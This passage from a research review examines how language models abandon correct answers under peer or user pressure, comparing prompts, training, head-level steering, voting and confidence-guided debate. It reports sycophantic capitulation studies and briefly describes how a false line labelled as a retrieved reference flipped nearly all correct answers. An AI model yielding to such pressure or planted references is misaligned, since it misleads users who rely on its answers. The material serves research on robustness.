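Instructions to stand firm face the same problem as filters. Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 models, which abandoned 11.2% of their correct MMLU answers when faced with one wrong peer and 22.8% when faced with four. On the questions used to compare methods, models with no countermeasure kept 74.9% of their correct answers against four wrong peers and accepted 59.6% of corrections from four correct peers. The table shows how six methods changed those rates.

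| Method | Right answers kept (points) | Corrections accepted (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One peer dissents with a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Focus only on the question and the facts | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Act as a confident, independent expert | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Change only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reconsider the question on its merits | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Reason step by step before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 |

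The first five methods fall close to the same line as the untreated models, so each reduces harmful changes of answer but also reduces corrections. The dissenter in the first row gives a wrong answer, which helps much less than a peer giving the right one.

Whether telling a model to reconsider on the merits helps overall depends on its peers. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and unanimous peers contradict it on a share w of those and correct it on a share c of the other 25. The instruction saves 75 × w × 0.079 right answers and loses 25 × c × 0.153 corrections, so it helps only if w is more than about 0.65 × c. Tests with scripted peers set both shares to 1. Real peers probably mislead a model less often than in those tests, since in *Geometric Parrots* they did little damage to right answers and corrected many wrong ones.

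Reasoning is the exception, but only on subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics. On these subjects, the model with reasoning kept 7.2 percentage points more of its right answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections. On subjects that depend on recall, neither rate changed clearly. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing the pattern, although a rater who knew only the written criterion agreed with their classification of 56 of the 57 subjects.

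Training can produce the same trade-off. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four open models on four datasets to keep right answers when a user objected without evidence. They then tested whether the models still corrected wrong answers after seeing a reference note. Training made the models give in less often in 12 of the 16 model-dataset combinations, but in 9 of those 12 it also made them worse at using evidence. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking task gave in 33 points less often but corrected its errors 49 to 54 points less often.

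However, the same model improved on both counts when answering questions about obscure people and works, so the trade-off is not inevitable. This is consistent with Hu's proposition, because a model can tell an empty objection from a reference note by reading the prompt, without knowing whether its first answer was right. Ma and colleagues found that the two behaviours rely on many of the same attention heads and neurons, which may be why training often changes both. Steering along directions adjusted to separate these behaviours gave modest gains, mainly through attention heads and only in some models.

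### Whether head-level steering survives the second count

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* reports a more encouraging result from two small open models that a user challenged with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The paper used probes to find the attention heads whose activations best separated flips from kept answers, then steered those heads away from flipping. On TruthfulQA, this lowered the flip rate from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma-3-4B and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B.

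The paper does not give the number of beneficial revisions under steering, but its other figures determine it:

beneficial revisions = right second answers − right first answers that the model kept

The published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, which gives the following counts.

| Model | Flips | Beneficial revisions | Net effect of the user's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 35 | 19 | −16 |
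| Gemma-3-4B, steered | 31 | 29 | −2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44 | 20 | −24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, steered | 21 | 18 | −3 |

Steering halved Llama's flips and lost only two beneficial revisions, while most of Gemma's gain came from additional corrections. Steering Llama's heads in a random direction was less selective, with 38 flips and only 13 beneficial revisions. Even with steering, the user's objection left both models' second answers slightly less accurate than their first.

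Steering's advantage over simpler methods is less certain. A system prompt that told Llama to stay truthful produced 79 correct second answers, almost as many as the 81 with steering, partly because it also improved the first answers. On MMLU and ARC, steering reduced flips less than on TruthfulQA in three of four cases, and by only 0.9 points for Gemma on ARC. The paper does not give the accuracy figures needed to calculate beneficial revisions on these datasets. Aamir and Bin Adil cut flips in Qwen2.5-7B by removing a capitulation direction, but beneficial revisions need to be counted there too.

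This is compatible with Hu's proposition, which covers filters that judge a finished change. Here the model wrote its second answer freely, so steering could also affect the answer itself. Unlike the peers in Hu's paper, the user didn't suggest another answer, so the model had no wrong answer to copy from the objection.

### Adding information before the change

Hu recommends improving what a model sees before it reconsiders, starting with its peers. A unanimous wrong group caused about 2.2 times as many flips as a mixed one. Peers are more informative when their mistakes are less alike, and *Odds Law* (2026) gives the number of independent voters that n correlated ones are worth:

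effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

If the correlation between voters is only 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates, which makes 30 models worth 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families, so choosing models from different developers may not be enough to avoid shared errors.

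*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. If wrong answers are this concentrated and all models are equally confident, Hu's formula puts the tipping point at about 47%, so a correct minority can win only if it includes more than about 47% of the models.

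In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), debates that began with more varied answers and used calibrated confidence beat both ordinary debate and voting on six benchmarks. But *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) notes that no method based on agreement can detect the mistake when every model gives the same wrong answer.

An outside check can catch some of those mistakes. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a reference note led untrained models to correct 54–64% of their wrong answers on average. The check has to be reliable, because Hu and Qu flipped nearly all correct answers with a false line labelled as a retrieved reference. Reworking the problem is also such a check when the model can complete the derivation, which fits Hussain and Nielbo's result for reasoning.

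A system can also use confidence earlier, to decide whether to consult peers at all. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model, the leader, first answers alone. If the token probabilities in its answer show little doubt, the system stops. Otherwise the leader reads a challenge from one peer and revises its answer. If it is still not confident, it reads a supporting peer's response and then, if needed, an expert's. The paper tests this on two older closed models that report token probabilities. The table shows results on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

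| Method | Gemini 2.0 Flash: accuracy | Tokens per question | GPT-4.1-mini: accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 80.0% | 700 | 73.0% | 1,000 |
| Vote of seven answers | 86.4% | 5,200 | 73.8% | 7,300 |
| Debate among three agents | 74.8% | 11,800 | 73.8% | 16,100 |
| Confidence-guided debate | 87.2% | 1,100 | 74.2% | 1,800 |

The method greatly reduces token use, but it answers only two to four more questions correctly out of 500 than voting does. Yoa and colleagues do not count harmful and beneficial changes separately, so part of the improvement over ordinary debate may simply come from exposing fewer right answers to peers.

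Deciding when to consult peers depends on how well the leader's confidence predicts whether its answer is right, so it has the same weakness as a filter. Across both models, answers with a probability of at least 0.99 were right only 85.5% of the time. A system that asks for help only when the leader is in doubt would miss the errors among these answers, about one in seven. Catching them requires a check that runs regardless of the leader's confidence.
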